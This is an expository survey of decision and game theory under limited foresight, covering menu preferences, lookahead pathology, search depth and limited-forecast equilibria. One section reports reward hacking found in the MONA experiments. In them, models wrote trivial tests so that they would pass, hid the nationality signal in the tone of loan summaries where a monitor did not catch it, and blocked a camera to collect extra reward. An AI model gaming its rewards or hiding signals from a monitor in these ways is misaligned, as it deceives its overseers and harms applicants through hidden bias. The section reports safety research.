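An agent who must choose one option today should take x, which is worth 5. Keeping both options open is worth 9, because the agent will choose x if it turns out to have the first taste and y if it has the second. The agent should therefore give up as much as 4 in value to keep y available, even though y looks worse than x today.

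This affects the value an agent should give to a position at the edge of its sight. If both options lie beyond that position, its value should be 9. Using the higher of the two options' average values gives only 5. Following random continuations, as Turrini's players do, gives 4.5, because half of them lead to the option the agent will not want.

Kreps did not assume that the agent has a list of future tastes. The theory starts with the agent's ranking of menus, which are non-empty sets of options from a finite list. The ranking must be complete and transitive, so that the agent can compare any two menus and never ranks them in a circle. It must also satisfy two further axioms:

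1. If menu M contains everything in menu N, then M is at least as good as N.
2. If adding the items in N to M makes M no better, then adding them to M together with any further items makes no difference either.

Under the first axiom, adding options never makes a menu worse. Under the second, options that add no value to a menu also add none to a larger menu that contains it. For example, if a diner gains nothing from adding meat to a menu of fish, they also gain nothing from adding it to a menu of fish and pasta.

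Kreps proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when there are a set of states S and a function U such that the agent ranks menus by

V(M) = sum over s in S of [ max over b in M of U(b, s) ].

Each state s stands for a possible future taste, and U(b, s) is the value of option b to someone with that taste. The formula has no separate probabilities because U already includes them. In the example, x has value 5 in the first state, y has value 4 in the second, and the other values are zero, so the sum for the full menu is again 9.

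An agent who knows what it will want never values a menu more than the best item on it. An agent who prefers a menu with both x and y to a menu with only one of them is therefore uncertain about its future tastes. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends this theory to problems such as saving, where each choice also determines the next menu. It does so with an equation that works backward one period at a time.

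### What the agent's menus reveal

In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted the theory as a model of unforeseen contingencies, since an agent may value flexibility without being able to say what might happen. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) pointed out a difficulty in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, which is that quite different sets of tastes can explain the same ranking of menus. They considered an agent who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. The table gives two possible explanations for a diner with three dishes.

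| | Explanation A: tastes 1, 2, 3 | Explanation B: tastes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Meat | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Pasta | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 under explanation A, and 3, 5 and 6 under explanation B. Both explanations rank longer menus higher, but they have no taste in common, because under A the diner always likes two dishes equally and under B the diner never does. The diner's ranking of menus is therefore not enough to tell which tastes the diner expects.

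Dekel and colleagues solved this by putting lotteries on the menu. Suppose the menu offers fish or a coin toss between meat and pasta, and a coin toss between fish and meat is then added. Under A, the menu is worth 2 with or without the addition. Under B, its value rises from 4.5 to 5, because a diner with the second taste prefers the new lottery to everything else on the menu. The diner would therefore pay for the addition only under B, which distinguishes the two explanations.

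They proved that an agent's preferences over menus of lotteries determine the set of future tastes essentially uniquely, provided that each future taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. The main condition is that the agent does not care about also being able to choose among a menu's items at random. The number of tastes then measures the agent's uncertainty, which Kreps's theory could not do.

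Dekel and colleagues' theory also drops Kreps's first axiom, that extra options never hurt. An agent may prefer a smaller menu because it fears temptation, because a commitment would help it in dealing with others, or because long menus are hard to think about. The grower whose sight will shrink also has reason to prefer a smaller menu, because the later choice will no longer serve what the grower wants now. A menu with only "tend" leads to 11, while one with both "tend" and "clear" leads to 2. The theory's representation shows in which future states an agent wants flexibility and in which it wants commitment.

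Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the agent foresees these tastes, and usually call the contingencies "subjective" rather than "unforeseen". The agent may have a list of possible tastes in mind, or may only behave as if it had one. In either case, the representation includes only tastes that affect how the agent ranks menus now. It omits any other taste, even one the agent will later have.

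An observer can detect such a taste by waiting for the second choice. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, combine the agent's ranking of menus with how often it later chooses each item. They identify when the two match and when the agent has completely overlooked tastes that later arise. Suppose an agent would pay nothing to add y to a menu containing x, but then chooses y half the time because it likes y better. The agent failed to foresee that it might prefer y. The combined evidence also separates probabilities from strengths of preference. In the first example, a value of 5 for x could come from an even chance of 10 or a one-in-four chance of 20. If the agent chooses x from the full menu half the time, the even chance of 10 is the right explanation.

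An agent who may stop foreseeing later outcomes and may change its tastes has to balance commitment against flexibility. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that by next spring the orchard grower will no longer care about the fruit, so that tending is worth −1 and clearing 2. A free contract to tend the trees is then worth 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 = 9.8 on average, still more than grain. Without a contract, a grower who is certain to still foresee the third year when next spring comes can expect 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.1. If the probability of foreseeing it is s, and does not depend on the grower's tastes, the orchard without a contract is worth 2 + 8.1s on average, which exceeds the contract's 9.8 only if s is above about 0.96.

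## Does seeing further always lead to better choices?

In the original example, a grower who sees all three years does better than one who sees only one or two. But a grower who sees more without seeing everything can end up worse off than one who sees less.

### A wider view of the wrong branch

Liu gives an example in which Alice makes two choices in a row, each between left (L) and right (R). She ranks the four outcomes, from best to worst, as RR, LL, RL, LR. At the start she sees only LR and RL. She prefers RL, so she goes right. From there she sees both RL and RR, and she chooses RR, her favourite. If she also sees LL at the start, she goes left because she prefers LL to RL, and the best she can then get is LL, her second choice.

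Seeing further hurts Alice because she sees both outcomes on the left but only the worse one on the right. An option looks as good as the best visible outcome it leads to, so seeing another outcome can never make an option look worse. It does harm if it makes the wrong option look better while the correct option's best outcome stays hidden. Once Alice sees RR, seeing the other outcomes doesn't change her choice.

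Seeing more still helps Alice on average. If she sees a random selection of the outcomes at the start, she goes right half the time when she sees one, two thirds of the time when she sees two, three quarters of the time when she sees three, and always when she sees all four.

Liu proved that an agent who sees everything another agent sees, and perhaps more, can do better, worse or equally well. Seeing the whole tree guarantees the best outcome, but a partial view does so only under the condition on first moves described earlier.

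Extending the horizon equally along every path can also lead to worse choices. Suppose the government pays 4 in the first year to anyone who plants an orchard, and forbids clearing it. The orchard then pays 4, −1 and 12.

| Horizon | Grain looks worth | Orchard looks worth | Choice | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 4 | Orchard | 15 |
| Two years | 6 | 3 | Grain | 9 |
| Three years | 9 | 15 | Orchard | 15 |

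A grower who looks two years ahead sees the cost of tending the trees but not the fruit, and ends up 6 worse off than a grower who looks only one year ahead. The one-year grower sees neither the cost nor the fruit, and chooses well only by luck.

### Deeper search with imperfect evaluations

The subsidized grower errs by giving no value to outcomes beyond the horizon. Even when that value is estimated, searching deeper can still lead to worse choices. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game that Judea Pearl had devised for analysing search methods. The board is a grid of squares, each randomly marked 1 or 0. The players take turns halving the board, one vertically and the other horizontally, and discarding one half. When one square is left, the player who moved last wins if it is a 1 and loses if it is a 0.

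A natural way to evaluate an unfinished game is to count the 1s on the board. Nau calculated how often a player using this count would choose correctly when one move wins and the other loses, a choice that guessing would get right half the time. Nau then simulated a variant with the same moves, in which each move changes the strength of a position only a little. These are the results with 14 moves left.

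| Moves searched | Correct choices in Pearl's game | Correct choices in the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 6 | 57.0% | 94.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |
| 13 | 100% | 100% |

Searching deeper in Pearl's game can lead to worse choices, which Nau called pathological. A player who searches 12 moves ahead does no better than one who tosses a coin. Searching one move further makes the choice perfect, because with one move left the count shows who will win. The decline happens even though the count becomes much more reliable towards the end of the game. With only three moves left, a one-move search chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time.

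In Pearl's game, errors grow as the search works back from the positions it evaluates. Suppose the evaluation misjudges 10 per cent of positions, independently. If both of a player's moves lose, the search wrongly finds a win when it misjudges either resulting position, which happens 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent of the time. If exactly one move wins, the search wrongly finds a loss 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of the time. After working back two moves, the search misjudges 14 per cent of positions. Looking two moves deeper therefore helps only if the evaluations there are accurate enough to offset this increase.

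Now suppose the two positions a player can move to are always both won or both lost. The search overlooks a win only if it misjudges both positions, which happens 1 per cent of the time. After working back two moves, it is wrong about only 2 to 4 per cent of positions. Real games lie between these cases, but a strong chess position usually leads to other strong positions. Nau suggested this as one reason chess programs had improved by searching deeper. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) calls it the most common explanation, and mentions a later finding that modelling evaluation errors realistically might be enough to remove the pathology.

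Looking ahead can sometimes be counterproductive in real games too. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found examples in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. The effect was strongest in games with many possible moves, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation that could take only a few values.

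The 8-puzzle has no opponent, so an opponent's moves cannot be the only reason that looking further can lead to worse choices. An agent acting alone picks the best-looking position at the edge of its foresight, which may look best only because the agent has overvalued it. Suppose one option is known to be worth 6. The other leads only to positions worth 5, but the agent judges each to be worth 3 or 7, with equal chances. If it sees one such position, it chooses wrongly half the time. If it looks one step further and sees two, it chooses wrongly three quarters of the time, and with four, 15 times out of 16. The earlier limit on the loss from wrong edge values does not rule this out, because it concerns the worst case and shrinks with depth only if the agent discounts.

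Programs that find routes across a map can also make worse choices when they search deeper, and *Thinking Too Much* describes this pathology as a practical problem. The evidence on how to prevent it conflicts. In small artificial search trees, Luštrek found that it disappeared if estimates of the remaining distance were never too high and were consistent from one position to the next. Sadikov and Bratko found that overly high estimates prevented it in the 8-puzzle. Bulitko et al., in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*, showed that it can occur even with estimates of the kind Luštrek recommended.

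### Too much search with perfect evaluations

Monte Carlo tree search values an option by the average result of the continuations it has tried. It searches more among options that look good, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. The standard version finds the best option if given unlimited time, but Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that more search can make its choices worse when time is limited.

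Researchers built random games with an adjustable critical rate. In a won position, one move is sure to keep the win, and the critical rate is the chance that any other move throws it away. At a rate of 1, every won position has exactly one correct move. Suppose each player always has two moves, and the player about to choose has a winning position. The table shows the share of later positions that are wins for that player.

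| Further moves after the choice | After the correct move | After the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% |

The difference between the two options halves with every move. If the search explores all branches evenly, about half of the positions it has examined lie at the deepest level, where the options look almost the same. Its averages therefore become less informative as the tree grows, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the bonus for exploring is large enough. A program that looked only one move ahead with the same perfect evaluations would never choose the wrong move.

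The experiments used searches of between 10 and 100,000 steps on 500 games for each combination of settings, with imperfect evaluations drawn from the scores of the chess program Stockfish. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse choices with every setting tested. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves to choose from and the search explored more evenly. At 0.5, it almost never happened.

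Nguyen and Ramanujan found that between 40 and 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9, so the conditions for the problem are common in a real game. They did not test whether the problem makes programs play real games worse. They recommend plotting the quality of the method's choices against the amount of search before relying on it.

### Long plans in an inaccurate model

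So far, the agents have known which moves are possible and what each one leads to. An agent that has to learn this from limited experience may do better with a shorter horizon, because it often knows least about distant outcomes.

Suppose the third-year fruit is worth 6 more or 6 less than its average, with equal probability. The grower does not know the average but has seen one neighbour's harvest and takes it as typical. The table compares the average results for two possible values of the fruit.

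| | Fruit worth 8 on average | Fruit worth 12 on average |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | 9 (grain) | 11 (orchard) |
| Two-year horizon | 9 | 9 |
| Three-year horizon | 8 | 10 |

The two-year grower ignores the fruit and always plants grain. The three-year grower plants an orchard if the neighbour had a good harvest and plants grain if not, so it makes the wrong choice half the time in both columns. The shorter horizon is better if the fruit is worth 8, and the longer one is better if it is worth 12. If the three-year grower could average many neighbours' harvests, it would nearly always make the best choice, but the two-year grower would learn nothing from them.

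*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) divides the loss from planning with a short horizon into two parts. Bias is what the agent would lose by planning with a short horizon even if its model were correct. Variance is the additional loss that comes from having only an estimated model. In the example, the two-year grower has a bias of 0 or 2 and no variance, while the three-year grower has no bias and a variance of 1. More data reduces variance but not bias, so the best horizon usually grows as an agent gains experience.

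Lefebvre and Durand build on a 2015 analysis by Jiang and colleagues, who studied how the best horizon depends on the accuracy of the model. Like them, they control the horizon with the discount factor, so that a factor of d corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − d) steps. Let D be the smallest discount factor beyond which seeing further would not change the best policy. An agent that uses a smaller factor d has a bias of at most

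κ·h·(D − d) / [(1 − D)·(1 − D·(1 − h))].

Here κ is the largest difference in value between any two positions. The quantity h, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much choosing with the shorter horizon can change the probabilities of the agent's next position. With D = 0.9, d = 0.5 and κ = 1, the limit is 4 if h is 1 and about 0.4 if h is 0.01. If h is 0, short-sighted choices lead to the same future positions as far-sighted ones, and the bias disappears. For example, a website can choose each recommendation separately if today's recommendations do not affect tomorrow's results. Lefebvre and Durand also derive a limit on the variance, which depends on κ in a similar way. An agent cannot calculate either limit exactly without knowing the true model, so the limits serve as a guide to choosing a horizon.

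They then generated 10,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two actions, and merged the situations into 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 groups. An agent could not tell apart the situations within a group. The fewer groups there were, the shorter the horizon the agent tended to need. With a single group, an agent that considered only its next reward lost nothing, because every action led to a future that looked the same. The researchers measured only bias and evaluated each agent within the merged problem, so their results do not show how much an agent lost by being unable to tell the situations apart.

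Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with discount factors from 0 to 0.98. They trained ten agents for each combination of discount factor and sensor noise and tested each agent 100 times. With accurate sensors, the longest horizon, about 50 steps, worked best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These results support the theory, but they come from a single simulated task.

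### Long plans for the wrong goal

An agent with accurate foresight can still do harm if it pursues the wrong measure of success. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect as much reward as possible, but the reward may not match what the developers want. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the developers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on hacks that take several steps, such as weakening a test and then passing it.

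Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), shortens the agent's horizon to one step. Ordinary training favours the action with the highest

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA favours the action with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval.

The overseer, which may be a person or another AI system, bases its approval on how useful it expects the action to be later. MONA is therefore a one-step lookahead in which the overseer provides the edge value. The agent can learn long plans if the overseer understands why each step is useful, but it gains nothing from setting up a later trick that the overseer doesn't foresee. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

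Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its programs passed these tests but did badly on better tests that it had not seen. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training also gave the model credit, when it wrote the tests, for the reward it earned later by passing them.

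In the second setting, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to accept or reject the application. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income and expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English teacher doubtfully. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

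The monitor probably didn't cause the model to hide the signal. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used hidden signals. They think it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a block going in. The agent could earn a second reward by using one block to obstruct the camera and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers varied the horizon and the accuracy of the overseer's approval. With perfect approval, a one-step horizon produced the intended behaviour, while longer horizons led the agent to obstruct the camera. With less accurate approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even when the approval was very noisy, there was a horizon long enough for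 the agent to complete the task but too short to lead it to obstruct the camera.

The hacking returned when approval was based on actual results, even though this might seem to make approval more accurate. In one version of the loan experiment, approval depended on how well a fixed copy of the model did with the summary. The model again learned to signal nationality, because the copy responded to the tone. An edge value that accurately predicts a faulty reward passes on the reward's faults. For MONA to work, approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

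MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move. In Go, winning is exactly the right goal, so this restriction would weaken the agent's play and bring no benefit. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing a program that just contains the expected answers. In 2025 the researchers advised against using it on the systems of the time, because better monitoring could still deal with most reward hacking. They intended it for later systems whose plans people may not be able to follow.

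The evidence comes from small experiments. Both language-model settings had only two steps, and in the programming task the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. The experiments show that a shorter horizon can remove a trick the researchers had deliberately made available, but not how much useful ability would be lost in long, realistic tasks.

### When it is safe to look further

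Looking further is safe if the agent has an accurate model, the right goal, and either a view of the whole tree or accurate edge values. An agent with a wrong model or a wrong goal can still choose badly, even if it sees the whole tree or has exact edge values. In the noisy-harvest example, the grower who saw all three years was the one who relied on the unreliable harvest, and in the grid, the longer horizons led the agent to block the camera.

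When these conditions hold only approximately, the agent can extend the earlier test for edge values to cover errors from hidden branches and the model. The option that looks best is the best if its estimated total leads by more than twice the largest possible error in any option's total. The subsidized grower with a two-year horizon estimates that grain is ahead by only 3 but leaves out third-year fruit worth 12, so the grower has no good reason to trust that lead.

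This test does not protect against a wrong goal, because the agent that blocked the camera estimated its rewards correctly. Even an agent that meets all the conditions may not benefit from seeing further when other agents are also making choices, since short horizons can sometimes sustain cooperation that full foresight would undermine.

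## What happens when agents with limited foresight interact?

When several agents choose, each has to forecast what the others will do, and they may look more or less far ahead than it does. Suppose the orchard bears fully only if a neighbour keeps bees. The neighbour would have to buy hives in the second year, and they would pay for themselves only in the third. With bees, the tended orchard brings 11 in total, as before. Without them, the fruit brings 4 instead of 12, so the total is 3. Grain brings 9 either way. If q is the probability that the neighbour looks far enough ahead to buy the hives, the orchard is worth 3 + 8q on average, so the grower should plant it only if q is above 3/4.

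In Grossi and Turrini's sight-compatible equilibrium, each player assumes that the others see what it sees. A grower who reasoned this way would plant the orchard and might end with a payoff of 3.

### Correct forecasts over a limited horizon

In 1995 the economist Philippe Jehiel proposed an equilibrium for players who can forecast only the near future. Two players move alternately for ever, and each action stays in force until the same player moves again. As Jehiel (1998), in *Learning to Play Limited Forecast Equilibria*, defines it, a player who looks n moves ahead has a forecast for every action it could take now. The forecast lists the next n moves, including the player's own. The player chooses the action with the highest

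u₀ + d·u₁ + … + dⁿ·uₙ,

where u₀ is its payoff in the current period, uₖ its payoff in the period of the kth forecast move, and d the discount factor. A limited forecast equilibrium is a pair of strategies that meets two conditions:

1. Each player always takes the action that is best by this sum.
2. Every forecast is correct, even for actions that the player never takes.

Since a forecast includes the player's own moves, Jehiel's players are never wrong about what they will do within their horizon. This accuracy can make them worse off. In the earlier example where clearing the orchard pays 7 in the second year, an ordinary two-year grower plants the orchard intending to clear it, then tends it instead and ends with 11. A grower who forecasts as Jehiel's players do has learned that they always tend an orchard once they have one, though the reason lies beyond their horizon. Over two years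 a tended orchard brings −1 and repeated grain brings 6, so this grower plants grain and ends with 9. *Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Learning* (Jehiel 2003) gives a similar one-person example, in which the agent ends with 1 although 2 was available.

Jehiel proved that an equilibrium always exists and that its forecasts repeat in a cycle. You can find one by starting with arbitrary responses at some distant date and working backward. A player's best response at any date depends only on how both players will respond over the next few moves. There are finitely many patterns of responses, so some pattern must recur. Repeating the stretch between two occurrences forever gives an equilibrium. The maximum length of the cycle depends only on how far ahead the players look and how many actions they have.

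### How players could learn to forecast correctly

Jehiel's 1998 article explains how players might learn to forecast correctly. Each player starts with a finite set of forecasting rules and acts on the one it finds most plausible. After each stretch of play, it compares every rule's predictions with what happened, and rules that predicted wrongly become less plausible relative to those that predicted correctly. Players occasionally make a mistake and act at random.

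Mistaken forecasts are essential to the outcome. In Jehiel's example, player 1 chooses up or down, player 2 chooses left or right, and each forecasts only the other's next move. Player 1 believes that player 2 will answer up with left and down with right. Player 2 believes that player 1 will always play up. Player 1 always plays up and player 2 always plays left, so everything they see fits their forecasts. Player 2 would in fact answer down with left too, but player 1 never discovers this because it never plays down.

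Suppose player 1 then goes down by mistake, and player 2 answers with left. Player 1's alternative rule, which predicts left after either move, becomes more plausible, but not enough to change player 1's behaviour. After a second mistake the two rules are equally plausible, and player 1 may switch to the alternative. If it does, it prefers to go down. Player 2 sees this and may revise its own rule, and from then on they play down, left, down, left. Both players' forecasts are now correct, including those for moves that neither player makes.

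If players never make mistakes, play can settle into any pattern in which their forecasts are right about what happens, even if they are wrong about what would happen after other moves. Jehiel proved that as mistakes become rare, players spend almost all their time in limited forecast equilibria. Isolated mistakes can overturn a wrong forecast, but overturning a correct one takes several mistakes close together, which is much rarer.

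Jehiel argues that this learning doesn't require much sophistication, because each player considers a finite number of simple, cyclical rules. But that number can be huge. With two actions each and a horizon of five moves, a player has 1,024 possible forecasts for a single moment and over a million rules for just two of its own moves in a row. The proof requires the player to start with every rule up to the maximum cycle length.

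### Why limited foresight can force cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows what a player gets, with illustrative payoffs.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the game is repeated forever, standard theory allows the players to cooperate if they are patient enough, but it also allows them to defect forever. In *Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation*, Jehiel (2001) found that players with limited foresight can sometimes cooperate forever but cannot defect forever.

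These players have a view of what lies beyond their horizon, but it varies unpredictably with their state of mind. In a simplified example, each player counts its payoffs in this period and the next without discounting, and has a hunch about everything later. Depending on the player's mood, the hunch can favour either action by up to 2.5. A player is then certain to take an action only if the payoffs it can foresee favour that action by more than 2.5.

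If both players always defect, a player who defects gets 1 now and 1 in the next period. A player who cooperates gets 0 now and at least 0 in the next period. Defecting therefore yields at most 2 more than cooperating, however the other player would respond. In some moods the player will still cooperate, so the players cannot keep defecting forever.

Cooperation can last under the following rule. Both players cooperate until one defects. The defector then does penance in the next period by cooperating while the other player defects, and afterward both cooperate again. A player who refuses to do penance, or who fails to defect against someone doing it, must do penance in the following period.

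| Situation | Keep to the rule | Break it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both should cooperate | 4 + 4 = 8 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 3 |
| Player doing penance | 0 + 4 = 4 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 3 |
| Player facing someone doing penance | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 5 |

Every difference is above 2.5, so the players follow the rule in every mood. Cooperation survives because a player who cooperates stands to lose 4 per period, compared with only 1 for a player who defects forever.

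The unpredictable moods cause this result, and a short horizon alone would not produce it. If the players ignored everything after the next period, defecting against a permanent defector would yield 1 more than cooperating, with nothing to outweigh that gain, and permanent defection would be stable again.

In standard theory, patience makes cooperation easier to sustain, but *Repeated Games and Limited Forecasting* (Jehiel, 1998) suggests that, with moods, cooperation may be easier when players are not too patient. Suppose the hunch in the example could favour either action by up to 3.5. Without discounting, the difference of 3 is too small to sustain cooperation. A discount factor of 0.6 reduces the difference to 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4, but the hunch concerns payoffs at least two periods away, so its maximum effect falls further, to 3.5 × 0.36 = 1.26. Cooperation is then stable, although permanent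 defection also becomes possible.

Limited foresight hinders agreement in some settings. Parihar's *Limited Foresight and Gridlock in Bargaining* models two parties that bargain repeatedly over policy, and measures foresight by the number of later agreements they take into account. Gridlock occurs if and only if their foresight is limited.

### Beliefs about what others see

Jehiel's players predict one another's moves without considering what anybody sees. In Turrini's games, by contrast, a player works out the others' moves from its beliefs about their sight. The example has three players. Ann can end the game at g or pass the move to Bob. Bob can end it at f or pass the move to Charles, who ends it at d or e. Ann sees all of this. She likes d best, then g, and likes e and f least. She thinks Bob likes e best, then f, then d. She reasons as follows:

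1. Charles sees only d, so he will choose d.
2. Bob thinks Charles sees only e, so Bob expects Charles to choose e.
3. Bob prefers e to f, so he will pass the move to Charles.
4. The game will therefore end at d, and Ann should pass the move to Bob.

If Ann assumed that everyone saw the whole game, she would end it at g. Bob would stop at f if Charles was going to choose d, and would pass if Charles was going to choose e, and Ann likes both f and e less than g. Her beliefs about what the others fail to foresee mean she can aim for d instead. But if those beliefs are false, and Charles does see e and prefers it, Ann gives up g and gets e.

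A belief structure extends this reasoning to chains of any length. For each sequence of later and later positions, it specifies what the player at the first position thinks the player at the second thinks, and so on, about what the player at the last can see and how that player values it. Its two main conditions are that players are right about what they themselves see, and that they never believe another player sees something they do not. The second condition is hard to avoid, since Ann cannot describe a branch she has never noticed. A player can therefore exploit an opponent who sees less but cannot guard against one who sees more, so Black in Grossi and Turrini's chess example would still allow the checkmate.

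Turrini proved that every such game has a solution in which each move is a best response to the player's beliefs. If each player assumes that the others share his or her sight and values, this solution is the sight-compatible equilibrium. If every player can also see the whole game, it is the ordinary backward induction solution.

Turrini proves that a computer can find a solution in polynomial time, within about (n log n)² steps for a tree with n positions. The proof relies on the tree having a depth of no more than log n, as it does when every position branches evenly. In a long, thin tree, the number of chains doubles with each further move, so a player who sees 20 moves ahead along a single line must consider more than a million chains. The running time is still polynomial in the length of the full list of beliefs, but not in the number of positions.

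### Uncertain foresight in the centipede game

In *Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (2022), Rampal models players who are unsure how far ahead their opponents look. Each player has one of several possible levels of foresight, and the others revise their beliefs about that level as the game goes on. Rampal proved that an equilibrium exists and used it to explain experimental results on bargaining and the centipede game.

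In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a growing sum or pass. The payoffs below are illustrative. The last column compares the two options for a player who sees only its own move. It uses a rule from *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020), which values passing at halfway between the lowest and highest payoffs the player could still get.

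| Move | If the mover takes (player 1, player 2) | Mover's view (take, pass) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, by player 1 | 4, 1 | 4, 33 |
| 2, by player 2 | 2, 8 | 8, 18 |
| 3, by player 1 | 16, 4 | 16, 36 |
| 4, by player 2 | 8, 32 | 32, 16 |

In a four-move centipede game, two players alternate, and each either takes, which ends the game, or passes. If nobody takes, player 1 gets 64 and player 2 gets 16. Under backward induction, player 2 would take at move 4, so player 1 would take at move 3, and so on back to move 1, where player 1 takes. Short-sighted players pass until move 4.

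Now suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is short-sighted. A far-sighted player 2 who passes at move 2 gets 32 if player 1 is short-sighted and 4 if not, an average of 9.6, which is more than the 8 from taking at move 2. Knowing this, a far-sighted player 1 passes at move 1 and takes 16 at move 3. A small chance of meeting a short-sighted opponent is therefore enough to make far-sighted players pass too.

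Rampal points out that reputation also matters here. If far-sighted players always took at move 1, player 2 could infer from a pass that player 1 was short-sighted. Player 2 would then be certain to pass, so a far-sighted player 1 would do better by passing. Because both kinds of player pass, player 2 learns nothing about player 1's foresight from the pass.

Passing depends on the edge value as much as on the short horizon. If players valued a pass at the lowest payoff they could still get, at move 1 they would compare 4 from taking with 2 from passing, and take immediately. Rampal acknowledges that the halfway rule looks arbitrary, but reports that it works well in other sequential games.

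Other explanations fit the same experiments. In *A Dynamic Level-k Model in Sequential Games*, Ho and Su (2013) explain both centipede and bargaining results by assuming that players guess which rules others follow, choose their own rules accordingly, and improve their guesses with experience. Kindness might also lead a player to pass, since passing usually helps the other player.

### Taking advantage of an inexperienced opponent

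To rule out kindness, Rampal designed a game that only one player can win. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by removing four minus the number the opponent has just removed. Before each game, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose wish counts. Winning pays 500 for the first player but only 200 for the second, and losing pays 50. An expert who goes first is therefore betting on a mistake. The bet is worthwhile for a risk-neutral player if the chance of a mistake is more than 1/3, because

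500 × 1/3 + 50 × 2/3 = 200.

Rampal ran an experiment with 154 participants, 74 of whom practised a game for 12 rounds while the others played an unrelated one. By the end of the practice, fewer than 3 per cent of the trained players chose to go first. Rampal then mixed the two groups and told everyone whether each opponent had practised. Trained players chose to go first significantly more often against untrained opponents than against trained ones. An opponent's mistake put a trained first player in a winning position 15 times, and the trained player won every time. In the first two mixed rounds, average earnings against untrained opponents were 216 for going first and 194 for going second. After that, the untrained players improved and going second earned more.

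In a second experiment, with 13 items, trained players had to judge their opponents' ability only from how they had just done in a similar game against a computer that played perfectly. The trained players were more likely to go first against someone who had lost to the computer. In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002), trained bargainers also ended up adjusting to untrained partners, with offers halfway between the equilibrium and what untrained players usually offered.

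Rampal compared how well three models fitted the choices. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight equilibrium | −924.3 | −944.2 |
| Ho and Su's model | −947.1 | −1111.9 |
| Quantal response (players err less often when errors cost more) | −949.1 | −1488.8 |

The limited-foresight model has an advantage because players made most of their mistakes when many items were left and almost none near the end, whereas players in Ho and Su's model make mistakes only through an added error term. In the first experiment, however, the limited-foresight model's lead over quantal response was barely significant. The second experiment is stronger evidence, because quantal response gives players no way to learn from an opponent's earlier game. None of the models explains why players preferred to remove a single item when five were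 left, where every move loses against a competent opponent.

### Can short-sighted players survive?

*Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2014) shows that short sight need not disappear over time, even if experts exploit short-sighted players. In its model, players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without knowing at first how long it will last. A player's foresight is how many rounds before the end they learn when the game will stop. Foresight here means early information rather than how far a player can see down the game tree.

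Suppose the payoffs are the same as earlier, every player looks either one or three steps ahead, and the two kinds of player can recognize each other. The table gives their payoffs over the last three rounds.

| | Against a one-step player | Against a three-step player |
|---|---|---|
| One-step player | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 |
| Three-step player | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

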